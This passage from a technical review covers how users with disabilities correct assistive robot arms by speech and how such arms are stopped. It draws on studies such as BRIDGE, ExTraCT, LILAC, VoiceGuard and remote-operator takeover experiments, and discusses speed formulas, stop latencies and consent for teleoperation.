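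To change position, the code shifts each waypoint toward or away from a body part. "Up" on a limb means toward the next joint closer to the trunk, so the tool moves from the wrist toward the elbow, not the ceiling. The shift away only applies within 10 cm of the body part, so if the user says "further from my mouth" and the nearest waypoint is 12 cm away, nothing changes.

A plain "slower" halves the speed and a plain "faster" doubles it. If the user says "slightly" or "much", the model chooses a different multiplier, up to a factor of about three in either direction. That limit is in the model's prompt, and a product should also enforce it in code, because the model may not follow its prompt. Whatever the multiplier, the gripper never moves faster than 10 cm per second.

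Along with the multipliers, the model writes one sentence for the robot to speak. If the request was clear, the sentence is an assurance, such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half." If it was unclear, as in "This doesn't feel good", the plan stays the same and the robot asks a question. Wang and colleagues keep these questions open-ended so that the user decides what to adjust. Someone who communicates by clicking would instead need a short list of choices, such as "softer", "slower" and "further away".

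### "Go slower near my wrist"

For a change of speed around a body part, BRIDGE multiplies the planned speed at each waypoint by

1 + (k − 1) exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here k is the multiplier from the language model, d is the waypoint's distance from the body part, and σ sets how far the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues chose σ = 0.07 m after pilot tests. If the user says "go slower near my wrist", k is 0.5. The last column of the table assumes a planned speed of 8 cm per second.

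| Distance from the wrist | Share of the planned speed | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 4.0 cm/s |
| 7 cm | 70% | 5.6 cm/s |
| 14 cm | 93% | 7.5 cm/s |
| 21 cm | 99% | 8.0 cm/s |

At 7 cm, for instance, the exponential is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, so the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.70. The arm slows down as it approaches the wrist and speeds up again as it leaves, with no sudden change at a boundary the user cannot see.

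The formula sets the robot's speed only at the waypoints, and the speed changes steadily between them. In the wiping task, each stroke had two waypoints on the arm being wiped, one near the wrist and one near the elbow. If these are 25 cm apart, the robot moves at about 82% of its planned speed 14 cm from the wrist, instead of the 93% the formula would give there. Keeping a correction local therefore requires closely spaced waypoints.

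### Changes that add up, and undoing them

Each correction acts on the result of the one before. If a spoon starts at 2 cm per second, "faster" raises its speed to 4 and a second "faster" to 8. A third would make it 16, but the cap holds it at 10. Wang and colleagues describe no such cap for force. If a user says "press harder" three times because she feels no difference, the robot aims for eight times the original force. The robot's own contact protection might prevent this, but a product needs a fixed limit in newtons that no series of requests can exceed.

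The user can also say "undo that", and the model applies the inverse of the last multiplier. This restores the original speed after a simple change such as halving, but it works less well in other cases. If the software stores the capped speed of 10 cm per second, undoing the third "faster" gives 5, although the speed before it was 8. Undoing "slower near my wrist" can leave the arm moving faster than it was at the start. If the same formula handles increases, the factor 7 cm from the wrist is 0.70 for the original command and 1.61 for the undo. Their product is 1.12, so the arm moves 12% faster than planned.

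Keeping only one exchange in memory causes another problem. If the user says "undo that" twice to go back two steps, the model's input at the second request includes only the first undo, which the model will probably reverse. Undoing would be more reliable if the software saved each version of the plan and restored an earlier one for the rest of the path.

BRIDGE has no longer-term memory of a user's preferences. Other systems learn from corrections, including YAY Robot and the one in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

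### BRIDGE with 18 older adults

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE on a Stretch 3 robot with 18 people aged 74 to 90, in an empty apartment at their independent living community. In the scratching task, the tool started near the left wrist and the participant had to direct it to stickers on the upper forearm. In the feeding task, the robot deliberately started slowly as it served three spoonfuls of applesauce, and the participant adjusted the speed. In the wiping task, the robot moved a dry washcloth along the forearm four times while the participant adjusted the pressure.

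Every participant did each task with three versions of the robot. One was the full system. A silent version made the same kinds of changes but never spoke, and carried on if a request was unclear. An unresponsive version paused when somebody spoke, as the others did, and then continued as before.

With both working versions, participants got the tool to the stickers and raised the feeding speed to three or four times its starting value. On average, the robot began its new movement 1.7 seconds after the end of the sentence, and the language model took 1.3 seconds of that time. In the full version, the robot asked a clarifying question after 17% of utterances.

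Participants rated the talking robot as more interactive than the silent one, were more confident that it had understood them, and found it easier to tell what had changed in its movement. Their ratings of control and task success did not differ significantly between the two. The robot's speech therefore seems to help people follow what it is doing, but there is no sign that it improved the result.

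All 18 people preferred the talking version. Everyone valued the clarifying questions, but opinions varied on the assurances, which one person thought could become "annoying" over time. A product could let users switch off the assurances and keep the questions.

Each participant had one session. BRIDGE relies on the user keeping still, so if she turns her head after the robot has planned its path, the waypoints are in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues don't report any participants with a speech or motor impairment, so the results don't show how well the system works for someone whose speech the recognizer often gets wrong.

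### Believing in a correction that did nothing

The unresponsive version produced the study's most important result for safety. In the scratching task, people could see that the tool wasn't heading for the stickers, and at least three quarters of them rated their success at 2 or lower out of 7. In the wiping task, the robot did not respond to any request to change the pressure, yet at least three quarters rated their success at 5 or higher. The wiping ratings did not differ significantly from those for the full system.

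Some people may have been content with the original pressure. But participants said they had felt it change, and some reported that the robot changed speed in the feeding task when it had not. The pause probably added to the impression, since a robot that stops when spoken to and then resumes seems to have understood the request. Wang and colleagues relate the result to the illusion of control, people's tendency to believe their own actions caused whatever happens next.

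Telling users that the robot may ignore them might not be enough to prevent this. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who believed that a fake AI system was helping them did better at a task, even when the researchers had told them to expect the system to perform poorly. People can also overlook real help. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, a few participants didn't notice robotic help with a slipping grip when it arrived about as fast as their own reactions, perhaps because they took the movement for their own.

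People notice some real changes without being told about them. Gupta and colleagues analyzed comments on a feeding robot that adapts its speed and its final distance from the mouth to the user's facial expressions. Participants didn't know which version of the robot they were using, yet 13 of 15 relevant comments described feeling in control because the robot seemed to respond to them. But people can make the same comment whether the robot responded or they only imagined that it did. Jim Strader, who took part in the BRIDGE study, said in Lindahl (2026) that the most interesting part was when the robot adjusted to what he said. Participants used both responsive and unresponsive versions, so such a remark is weak evidence of whether a particular correction worked.

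This weakens the user's role as the person who catches mistakes. She can be relied on to notice a misplaced tool if she can see it, but not to notice that the robot has ignored a request about pressure, especially if a spinal cord injury has taken away the feeling in that part of her body. If the robot ignores "gentler", it may do no harm to healthy skin, but it could injure fragile skin while the user believes the problem is solved.

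The robot therefore has to check whether its corrections worked. Its software can do this by comparing force sensor readings from before and after the request. The spoken assurance in BRIDGE describes only the intended change, because the model writes it together with the multipliers, before the arm has moved again. If the force control then fails, the assurance strengthens the user's false belief that the pressure has fallen. It would be safer for the robot to say "I'll press more gently" at first and "that's lighter now" only after the sensor has confirmed it.

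### How much is "a bit"?

People rarely give numbers when they correct a movement, and language models handle vague requests badly if they have to choose the movement themselves. In *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control*, Wang, Robbiani and Guo (2024) let the model Llama 3 set target positions for a Sawyer robot arm. When they typed "move the arm up", the gripper rose by about 50 cm but also moved about 50 cm horizontally. It did much better with exact coordinates, which users can't be expected to supply, but it still ended 5 cm above the requested height, which is the distance between the mouth and the nose.

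Newer systems let the model choose only the direction and rough size of a change to the movement. Kwon and colleagues map "slightly", "more" and "much" to three ranges, from 30% to 100% of the largest step the arm's controller allows. They set the ranges by trial and error, and the right values differ from robot to robot.

The right size for a correction also depends on the situation. *ExTraCT* (2024), a correction method that Yow, Garg and colleagues published in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, gives the example of "slightly closer", which might mean 2 cm when the gripper is 10 cm from a cup but 10 cm when it is 30 cm away. Near the face, a team could let each user set how far "a bit" is, perhaps 1 cm, and repeat the command as often as she likes. Each step has to be large enough for her to notice, or she may think a correction took effect when it didn't.

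ExTraCT used one fixed size for every change to the robot's movement. It compared the user's sentence with a list of stock phrases, each linked to a preset change such as moving up, moving left or passing closer to a particular object. A small language model scored how similar each phrase was in meaning to the user's sentence. If no phrase scored at least 0.6, the robot told the user that it hadn't understood.

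Fifteen people tried the method in a simulation and gave 225 corrections, of which 27 failed. Twelve of those asked for something that wasn't on the list, such as moving below the fridge. Ten contained two requests, and the method could handle only one. The remaining five are the most worrying, because the software matched the sentence to the wrong phrase. For example, it matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple" and moved the arm in the wrong direction. Sentences with opposite meanings can share most of their words and score as very similar, so the 0.6 threshold doesn't catch them.

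Adding the mismatched sentences to the list fixed these errors, and a current language model should make fewer of them. Moving in the wrong direction is still the worst possible error when the object is a face, so the robot should announce the direction before it moves. In later tests with a real arm, the five participants typed their corrections and sat out of its reach, and a dummy replaced the person receiving an apple. ExTraCT also changed the bite size and speed of a feeding robot in a demonstration, but the participants didn't test this.

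### Correcting what the joystick does

In BRIDGE and ExTraCT, the robot carries out the corrected movement by itself. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) instead presents LILAC, in which a spoken correction changes what the joystick does and the user makes the movement.

One task was to put a book on a shelf. After the first instruction, the two joystick axes moved the gripper along useful routes toward the book and the shelf. If the book arrived at the wrong angle, the user said "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the joystick left then tilted the gripper. When the book was straight, she pressed a button to cancel the correction, and the joystick worked as it had before.

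The calculation behind this is short. A neural network uses the latest sentence, and the positions of the robot and objects if they matter, to produce a table of numbers, B. The movement is

a = B × z

where z contains the two joystick values and a contains six, three for the gripper's change of position and three for its rotation. A correction changes B. If the user lets go of the joystick, z is zero and so is a, which means the arm doesn't move. A misunderstood correction therefore shows up as a movement in the wrong direction under the user's own hand, and she can let go at once.

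Twelve university students completed more tasks with LILAC than with either the same joystick system without corrections or a robot that worked alone. All three systems learned from the same small set of demonstrations, including 50 of complete tasks. The robot working alone would probably have done better with the amount of training data normal today.

The study also revealed some problems. LILAC interpreted each sentence separately, so it couldn't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". Some students used "tilt" and "rotate" from their own point of view and others from the robot's. Some gave so many corrections that they moved the arm one axis at a time, which is the slow control that speech was meant to replace. LILAC also requires a joystick, so it doesn't help users who can't hold one.

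*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) applies a related idea to the large models that now control many robots. These models can produce a movement as a sequence of short codes, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Chan and Kao insert the user's simple input into that sequence, and the model continues from there without extra training. The movement stays smooth because the input guides the model without overriding it, but a user who sees the arm heading for her eye needs to be able to override the model.

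### When the user changes her mind

Sometimes the robot has done exactly what the user said, but she said the wrong thing or wants something else. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that a team at Tufts University and the company Thinking Robots built for this situation. It listens for words that often introduce a correction, such as "actually", "sorry", "oops", "I mean" and "wait". Because "wait" can also begin an ordinary instruction, the system then checks whether the new sentence resembles the previous one.

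If the user corrects a command while the robot is moving, the robot stops and replaces the part of the command that changed. For example, if the user says "retrieve the block from the Alpha desk" and then "actually, use the Beta desk", the correction names only a place, so the robot changes the desk and still looks for a block. This can go wrong if the Beta desk has only a ball on it, because the user probably meant the ball but the robot will look for a block.

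When the user changes a request partway through, the robot also has to account for what it has already done. In a demonstration, an arm assembling a meal had placed a soda on the plate when the operator asked for a different meal. The software compared the plate with the new order, found that the soda didn't belong, and had the arm remove it before adding anything else. When the operator only swapped grapes for fries, the arm had so far placed just the peanut butter, so it had nothing to remove.

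An assistive robot needs to compare a correction with what it has already done. If the user says "I mean the water" while the gripper is holding her tea, the robot has to put the tea down somewhere safe before it reaches for the water. Some things can't be reversed, such as a broken cup or a mouthful she has already swallowed.

Thierauf and colleagues compared their system's interpretations with those of 30 people, who read instructions and clicked on pictures. The system and the participants agreed in 997 of 1,080 cases (92%). Agreement was lowest, at 79%, when one relative movement replaced another, as in "Move down" followed by "Move up instead". The system undoes the first movement before beginning the second, but not everyone read the instructions that way. For a spoon near the mouth, the two readings could differ by several centimeters, so the robot should ask the user or move in small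 steps.

Current language models don't need a list of correction words, but they still often get the new plan wrong when an instruction interrupts a plan under way, as the simulation by Stoyanchev and colleagues showed. Ordinary software could catch some of these errors if the robot kept a separate record of what the gripper holds and what the robot has already moved, like the one in the Tufts system.

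### Corrections that come too late

People often wait before they correct a robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 120 people who watched a robot arm insert shapes into holes and could push it at any time. Only 6.5% of the data came from people who first stepped in before the arm had covered 70% of its path, and many waited until the end.

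In the BRIDGE study, by contrast, participants watched briefly, then made over 80% of their changes before the scratching and wiping tasks were 65% complete. The tasks probably explain the difference. A misplaced scratching tool is visibly wrong from the start, whereas an arm that will miss a hole by a centimeter looks fine until it gets there. Bringing a cup to the lips is more like the second case.

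Speaking a correction adds to the delay. If the path to the mouth is 50 cm long and the user notices a problem 70% of the way there, the arm has 15 cm to go. At BRIDGE's top speed of 10 cm per second, it arrives in 1.5 seconds, about as long as it takes to say "a little lower, please". BRIDGE pauses only after the sentence has ended, so the pause would come too late. The average delay of 1.7 seconds doesn't include speaking time. A correction from a user who types, like Henry Evans, would arrive even later.

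The robot could pause as soon as it hears the user's voice, but it would then also stop whenever she talks to somebody else. These extra stops may be acceptable in the last few centimeters before the face. For users who type or click, a few large buttons for "higher", "lower", "slower" and "back" would be faster than entering a sentence.

It also helps if the user can correct the robot sooner. *CoRI*, an earlier system from some of the researchers behind BRIDGE, describes the robot's next movement in words before it begins, based on the planned path, speed and force. The user can then object while the arm is still at a distance. The waiting point in the drinking example also lets the user object before the cup reaches her, because it is close enough there for her to see whether it is too high.

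## Making sure the user can stop the robot

When a correction would come too late, the user has to be able to stop the arm. The stop can't depend on the language model, because a mistake by the model may be the reason she wants to stop the arm. It can't depend on the network either, since a connection can drop any time.

Some designs handle "stop" like any other request. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan et al., 2024) connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to an Obi feeding arm and gave the model functions for starting, pausing and stopping. To stop the arm, the user says "Hey Obi" and then the command, and the model has to write code that calls the right function. At a demonstration of an earlier version, the network and the model took a few seconds to respond, and some visitors repeated themselves because they couldn't tell whether the robot had heard them. A model could also fail to call the stop function,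 for instance if it interpreted "stop" as a remark to a caregiver.

The 11 older adults who tried the final version gave it a median rating of 7 out of 7 for feeling in control. But none of them had a disability, and the rating covers the whole session, so it is weak evidence about the stop.

VoiceGuard's stop detector runs on the laptop, needs no wake phrase, and signals the arm's controller directly. In Xiao and Cossovich's tests, an approaching arm halted in all 20 trials, and its joints stopped moving a median of 210 milliseconds after the end of the stop word.

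Twenty trials can't rule out an occasional failure, and Xiao and Cossovich report only the median delay, although the slowest stop matters more. The detector also fails if the laptop freezes or somebody mutes the microphone, so the user needs another way to stop the robot that bypasses both.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

The distance the arm covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. The table combines figures from two systems to illustrate this. The 0.21 seconds comes from VoiceGuard. The speed of 10 cm per second is the limit in BRIDGE, the spoken-correction system by Wang and colleagues, and 1.3 seconds is its average wait for its language model. BRIDGE pauses before it queries the model, so the last column describes a hypothetical robot that keeps moving until the reply arrives. The times for saying the word are assumptions.

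| | Detector on the device | Stop through a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after the end of the word | 0.21 s | 1.3 s |
| Distance during that delay | 2.1 cm | 13 cm |
| Distance while the user says "stop" in 0.4 s | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Total | 6.1 cm | 17 cm |
| Total if the word takes her 1 s | 12.1 cm | 23 cm |

In the drinking example, the cup waits 15 cm from the user's mouth. If it moved toward her at 10 cm per second and she began to say "stop" as soon as it started, the detector would halt it about 9 cm from her lips. With the language model, the cup would reach her before the model replied. The real difference between the two systems would probably be larger, because the 1.3 seconds leave out speech recognition and braking, while VoiceGuard's figure includes both. Neither column includes the time she needs to notice the problem.

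At 3 cm per second, the speed suggested earlier for the final approach, the totals for the quicker speaker fall to 1.8 cm and 5.1 cm. A slower arm moves less during every delay, including the user's reaction time. For someone who needs a full second to say the word, the arm covers most of the distance with the detector while they are speaking, so a faster detector would hardly help, but a switch might.

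### Stops that don't need a voice

Even a user who speaks clearly can't always give voice commands. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* that people who controlled their devices by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't do so while talking or chewing. The team's robot also has a standard accessibility button, mounted within the user's reach, that triggers an emergency stop without speech.

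Such a button needs very little strength. *Human Robot Interface for Assistive Grasping* (2018) describes a switch that responds to 10 grams of force, about the weight of two sheets of printer paper, from any direction. The switch steps through a menu, and the software acts only when the user lets go, ignoring presses shorter than 0.1 seconds or longer than 3 seconds. This timing helps filter out accidental presses, but it would be dangerous for a stop switch, because a frightened user may hold the switch down. A stop switch should act as soon as the user presses it.

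More people can use a stop button on a screen. The robot in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) accepts any device that works like a one-button mouse, including head trackers and eye trackers. But the user first has to move the pointer to the button, and other software can cover the button. For one participant in Nanavati and colleagues' study, full-screen pop-ups often covered the robot's app.

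| Signal | What the user needs | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken word | A voice the detector recognizes | While she chews or coughs; in a noisy room; when her voice is weak |
| Button or light-touch switch | One small, reliable movement | The switch slips out of reach; a spasm presses it or keeps her from pressing it |
| Head switch | Enough neck movement to touch it | She slides down in her chair; the arm or cup blocks her head |
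| Sip-and-puff | Control of her breath | A spoon is in her mouth; saliva blocks the straw; she coughs |
| Gaze | Steady eye movement | She is watching the spoon instead of the screen; the arm hides her eyes from the tracker |

Every user should have two ways to stop the robot, and no single event should disable both. Voice and sip-and-puff are a poor pair for a feeding robot because a spoon in the mouth blocks both. A speech detector and an on-screen button fail together if they run on the same laptop. Jacobs, in *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, describes the two-channel systems that machine builders use, which duplicate the sensors and every part of the control system so that one failure can't cause an accident. The most reliable class also protects against common-cause failures, in which one event disables both channels.

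Jacobs also reports that a draft of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, required the emergency stop on robots that carry people to reach the second-highest of five reliability levels. A speech detector on an ordinary laptop is unlikely to reach that level. It would be sensible to give a user who can speak and turn her head both the speech detector and a head switch with its own wire to a stop circuit in the arm.

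A user who can move only her eyes may have no separate way to signal a stop. The robot could then approach her face only while she keeps looking at a target, and stop if she looks away, if she closes her eyes, or if the eye tracker loses her. Looking at the target continuously would be tiring for a whole meal but may be acceptable for the last few centimeters of the approach.

A stop device can also break without anyone noticing. On Nanavati and colleagues' robot, a program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The arm stops if it receives no "all clear" message for half a second, so a loose cable interrupts the meal instead of leaving the user with a button that doesn't work. But at 10 cm per second, the arm could travel 5 cm in that half second, so a shorter limit would be better near the face. The robot also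 aborts its approach to the face if it measures more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of 100 grams, which protects a user who can't signal in time.

### False stops, and stops by other people

A detector that responds to anyone's voice will also respond to the television. This would happen in ordinary use, since the man who tested Nanavati and colleagues' robot at home wanted to watch television over dinner. The team's five other participants took 51 to 57 minutes to eat a meal. If a character on screen said "stop" every ten minutes, the robot would halt about five times during a meal that long. Xiao and Cossovich don't report how often VoiceGuard stopped by mistake.

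The detector should be sensitive, because a missed stop command can injure the user, while a false stop usually requires only a click from her. But if it interrupts her too often, she may switch it off. Choosing a stop word that people rarely say on television would reduce false stops. Limiting the detector to the user's own voice would be riskier, because it might not recognize her when she is tired or frightened, and it would not respond to a caregiver who sees the cup tipping.

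Caregivers should be able to stop the robot too. On a Stretch, they can press the button on its head. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a steering error brought a Stretch's arm and wrist into contact with the user's torso. The contact caused no injury, and Stretch's force limits give some protection, but a nearby caregiver can stop the robot before the arm touches anyone.

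Pressing a stop button in time is harder than it sounds. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people kept a hand over a red stop button. When one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the woman at the button pressed it but wasn't sure she had done it properly. She had also worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment. Caregivers therefore need practice, and they need to know that the user would rather have an unnecessary stop than a late one. The robot should confirm every stop with a light or sound.

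A remote operator also needs a stop control. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, published by EUR-Lex (2026), allows only one control position to be active at a time, but it exempts stop controls from this rule. An operator's stop signal has to cross the network, so it can only supplement the user's own stop control. If the connection fails while the operator is steering, the arm has to stop automatically. The regulation requires this of remote-controlled mobile machines when no valid signal arrives within a set time.

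### Standing still is not always safe

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three types of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once, category 1 brings the machine to a halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. CEN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the European edition of ISO 13482, refers to this standard but doesn't cover medical devices, and Obi is a medical device in the United States. A second edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics*, is in the approval phase.

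*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes NimbRo, a robot with two emergency stops that a distant person operates through a headset and gloves. One stop makes the arms hold their position and lets a helper move them by hand. The other cuts the battery power, which also shuts down the sensors and the computer. On an assistive robot, the second kind would leave a remote operator unable to see the user or move the arm away. Many cheap arms also have no brakes, so they sag when they lose power.

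The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as fast as possible without creating additional risks, and allows it to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. When stopped, an assistive robot can freeze, let its joints go limp, or retreat. The right response depends on what it is doing at the time. A design team could start from the defaults below but would have to test them on its own robot.

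| Situation | Main danger | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is carrying a cup, away from the user's face | A spill or a dropped cup | Freeze and keep the grip closed |
| A fork is in her mouth | She coughs or moves her head against it | Retreat slowly, straight out of the mouth |
| The robot is holding up her arm to wash it | Her arm falls | Freeze and keep supporting it; lower it when she asks |
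| Her hand is caught between the robot and the tray | The arm keeps pressing | Release the pressure by backing away |
| The robot's position or force readings are unreliable | A retreat could go the wrong way | Freeze and call a person |

Letting a robot arm go limp is useful mainly when somebody nearby can push it away, so it does little by itself for a user who can't lift her own arms. It is safe only if springs or motors still carry the arm's weight, since otherwise the arm may fall on the user.

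Retreating is the hardest of the three to get right. If she has bitten down on the fork, pulling it out could hurt her teeth, so the robot should wait until the force drops. A utensil that detaches under load, like Obi's spoon, gives some protection if the robot pulls too soon. The robot should plan and store its exit path before the fork enters her mouth, because it may have to retreat without the camera, the network or the language model. A second stop signal should halt the retreat, for instance if she feels the fork catching on her lip.

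The user should also know in advance what "stop" will do. Someone who expects the arm to freeze may mistake a retreat for another malfunction. The user and her therapist can try each response with an empty spoon before the first meal.

### Who may restart the robot

Restarting should take more effort than stopping. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, and somebody has to start it deliberately. The regulation makes an exception for automatic machines that can restart without creating a hazard, but designers shouldn't apply it to a robot that works next to someone's face. The arm must also stay still when the power or network comes back.

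The user should normally be the one to restart the robot, because the arm will be moving toward her. If a caregiver or remote operator stopped it, that person may have seen a danger she doesn't know about, such as a cracked cup, and should release the stop before she decides whether to continue. If she can't answer because she is choking or has fallen asleep, the caregiver may move the arm away but shouldn't resume the meal.

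Once the user has stopped the arm, a word from the television must not restart it. In VoicePilot, the language model can call a function that resumes the interrupted program, so a misheard remark could restart the arm. It would be safer for the robot to ask whether to continue and wait for a click or a press of a separate switch.

After a pause, the user may want the robot to do something other than finish the old movement. When a user pauses Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot, the app offers several options for what to do next, and she can also steer the arm herself. She may have turned her head during the pause, or a caregiver may have moved the cup, so the robot has to locate both and repeat its checks before the arm moves again. Its first movement should be slow enough for her to stop it again.

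## Calling in a remote operator and returning control

A robot that has stopped safely may still be unable to finish its task. Suppose a mobile robot is fetching a bottle of water from the kitchen for a user in bed. The bottle slips from the gripper and rolls under the table, where the robot's software can't find it. The user can't correct the robot because she can't see the kitchen. A remote operator can look under the table through the robot's cameras, pick up the bottle by teleoperation and let the robot finish the delivery.

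Picking up the bottle takes the most skill, but a takeover can also go wrong before or after that.

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | A sensor registers that the gripper has closed on nothing | The robot arrives empty-handed or keeps searching |
| Make the robot safe | The robot stops and lowers its arm | People have to keep clear of a raised arm until somebody answers |
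| Ask the user | "I dropped the bottle. May an operator look through my cameras and pick it up?" | A stranger sees into her home without her knowledge |
| Brief the operator | The operator reads what she asked for and what failed | The operator picks up a bottle of juice instead |
| Take over | The robot suspends its own plan and the operator steers | The software and the operator both try to move the arm |
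| Report what changed | "The water bottle is in the gripper" | The language model sends the robot to look for a bottle it is already holding |
| Replan | The model writes new steps, which pass the usual checks | The robot resumes the old plan and opens its gripper |
| Return control | The operator disconnects, the video ends and the robot tells the user | She doesn't know who is moving the robot or whether somebody is still watching |

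The robot has to be in a safe state before it calls a remote operator, because the operator may take minutes to answer. If it calls with a fork still near the user's face, she has to hold her head still until the operator logs in.

Answering a consent request should take the user one click, and the robot should treat silence as a no. To save effort, she could agree in advance to certain takeovers, such as picking things off the kitchen floor. She should decide beforehand what happens if she can't respond, for instance after choking. Some users would want an operator to look in at once, while others would prefer the robot to phone a caregiver. If she refuses a takeover, the robot can stay parked until a caregiver comes or let her steer it.

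### Briefing the operator and passing control across

The user can follow the briefing if it takes place in front of her. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) set this up on Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. When the robot can't find its way or grasp an object, it asks the operator for help in a text chat that the user can read. The user and the operator also both see the robot's camera view. If the robot asks for help with the wrong bottle, the user can correct it before the operator starts. The team chose text because speech recognizers make mistakes and people in different places talk over each other.

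In one experiment, people felt the most affinity for a robot that worked alone, less for one that openly asked an operator for help, and least for one that an operator controlled throughout. Affinity meant a feeling of friendliness and a good relationship, so the ranking doesn't measure safety or usefulness. It suggests that a robot can openly call for help without making the same impression as one under full remote control.

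When a remote operator takes over, the arm may swing round to match the hand controller if the controller and the gripper point in different directions. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk on an industrial arm that tightens bolts. The operator steers with a stylus, and the screen helps the operator connect it to the arm when the stylus and the tool point the same way. An assistive robot holding an open cup needs the same precaution. The bolting operator also has to approve the result of every step before the next one begins. On an assistive robot, the operator could approve the grip on a bottle, but only the user should approve anything that touches her.

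The operator's report should cover where the objects are now, what the gripper holds and what still has to be done. Operators make mistakes too, so software should compare the report with the gripper's sensor reading. If the operator reports that the bottle is in the gripper but the fingers are fully closed, the robot should ask again before it drives off.

### Help on request with six pieces of trash

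*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle of this procedure, from the request for help to the new plan. In a space furnished like a home, Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, picked up trash and put it in a box on Kachaka, a small transport robot, which carried it to a collection area.

OpenAI's language model o3 planned one action at a time and was told whether each one had succeeded. After a failure, it could try again or call a "help" function. If it called for help, it wrote a request, for example that it couldn't find the object and needed somebody to grasp it, and stopped planning. The operator steered Fetch with a virtual-reality headset and Kachaka with a smartphone, then typed what they had done. The model used that report to choose its next action.

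The researchers compared this with full autonomy, in which the robots never asked for help, and with full teleoperation. Twelve people took part, and each test lasted up to 25 minutes. Three of the six pieces of trash were easy to collect, such as a partly filled bottle, and the rest were hard, such as an empty bottle that tipped over or waste paper that the camera might not recognize. The table shows the average number of pieces that reached the collection area.

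| | Full autonomy | Help on request | Full teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trash (6 pieces) | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Easy pieces (3) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hard pieces (3) | 0.0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |

Without help, the robots got stuck. Fetch repeatedly searched for an object it couldn't detect, or dropped one without noticing and kept searching. Trash counted only once Kachaka had delivered it, so some grasps may have succeeded despite the score of zero. Both versions with a human operator did significantly better than full autonomy (p = 0.0058 for each). But even full teleoperation delivered less than half of the trash, so an operator does not guarantee that the task gets done.

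### Why p = 0.25 does not mean equal

The difference between help on request and full teleoperation was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. This result does not show that they are equally good, because a test with only 12 people can easily miss a real difference when their scores vary as much as these did.

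The study leaves open whether full teleoperation collects more pieces than help on request. Full teleoperation was ahead by 1.1 pieces, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.2. A rough calculation that treats each person's two scores as unrelated gives a 95% confidence interval for that lead of about −0.5 to 2.7 pieces. That range includes both a slight advantage for help on request and full teleoperation collecting more than twice as much. To show that the two are practically equal, researchers would have to decide in advance which difference is too small to matter, say half a piece, and then test enough people for the whole interval to fit within that limit.

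The order of the tests adds to the uncertainty. All participants did full teleoperation first, after 30 minutes of practice. Help on request came second, after another 10 minutes, and full autonomy came last. By the second test, participants had spent up to 65 minutes practicing and steering the robots, which probably improved their scores, though eye strain from the headset may have lowered them.

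Hasegawa and colleagues also point out that they can't separate the benefit of the report from the benefit of the physical help. Doing so would require a test in which the operator helps but the model receives no report. They did not study what happens when the robot misjudges its own success. Their software counted a drive as successful once it had found a path, whether or not the robot arrived.

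Some of the problems came from the operators, who sometimes typed unclear advice instead of taking over. Advice also helps little when the robot can't see the crumpled paper it is supposed to pick up. When the robot requests help, it should specify whether it needs information or someone to steer it, and the screen should separate the "take over" button from the text box.

Operators also caused collisions. In one case, the operator had already put the paper in the box and was returning Fetch to its starting posture when the robot hit Kachaka. After a serious collision, the researchers reset both robots while the clock kept running, but a user at home may have nobody to do that. Once the operator has finished the difficult part, it would be safer for the robot to fold its own arm along a path its software has checked.

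Some participants said help on request was less tiring than steering throughout, but the workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The participants were 11 students and a researcher, in their 20s and 30s. None was a disabled user waiting for the result, so the study can't show how well consent or waiting would work for such users.

### Who can be the operator

The operator has to know both the robot and the user, and few people know both well.

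| Operator | Advantages | Drawbacks | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Has the most practice; can work nights | Doesn't know her habits or speech; is a stranger | Dropped objects and stuck robots, away from her body |
| Family caregiver | Knows her habits and understands her speech | May be asleep or at work; gets little practice | Finding things; tasks where her habits matter |
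| Therapist | Knows which positions are safe for her | Has few hours to spare and other patients | Setting up a new task, by appointment |
| The user, from another room | Needs no briefing and no stranger | May be slow or tired | Looking around and unhurried tasks |

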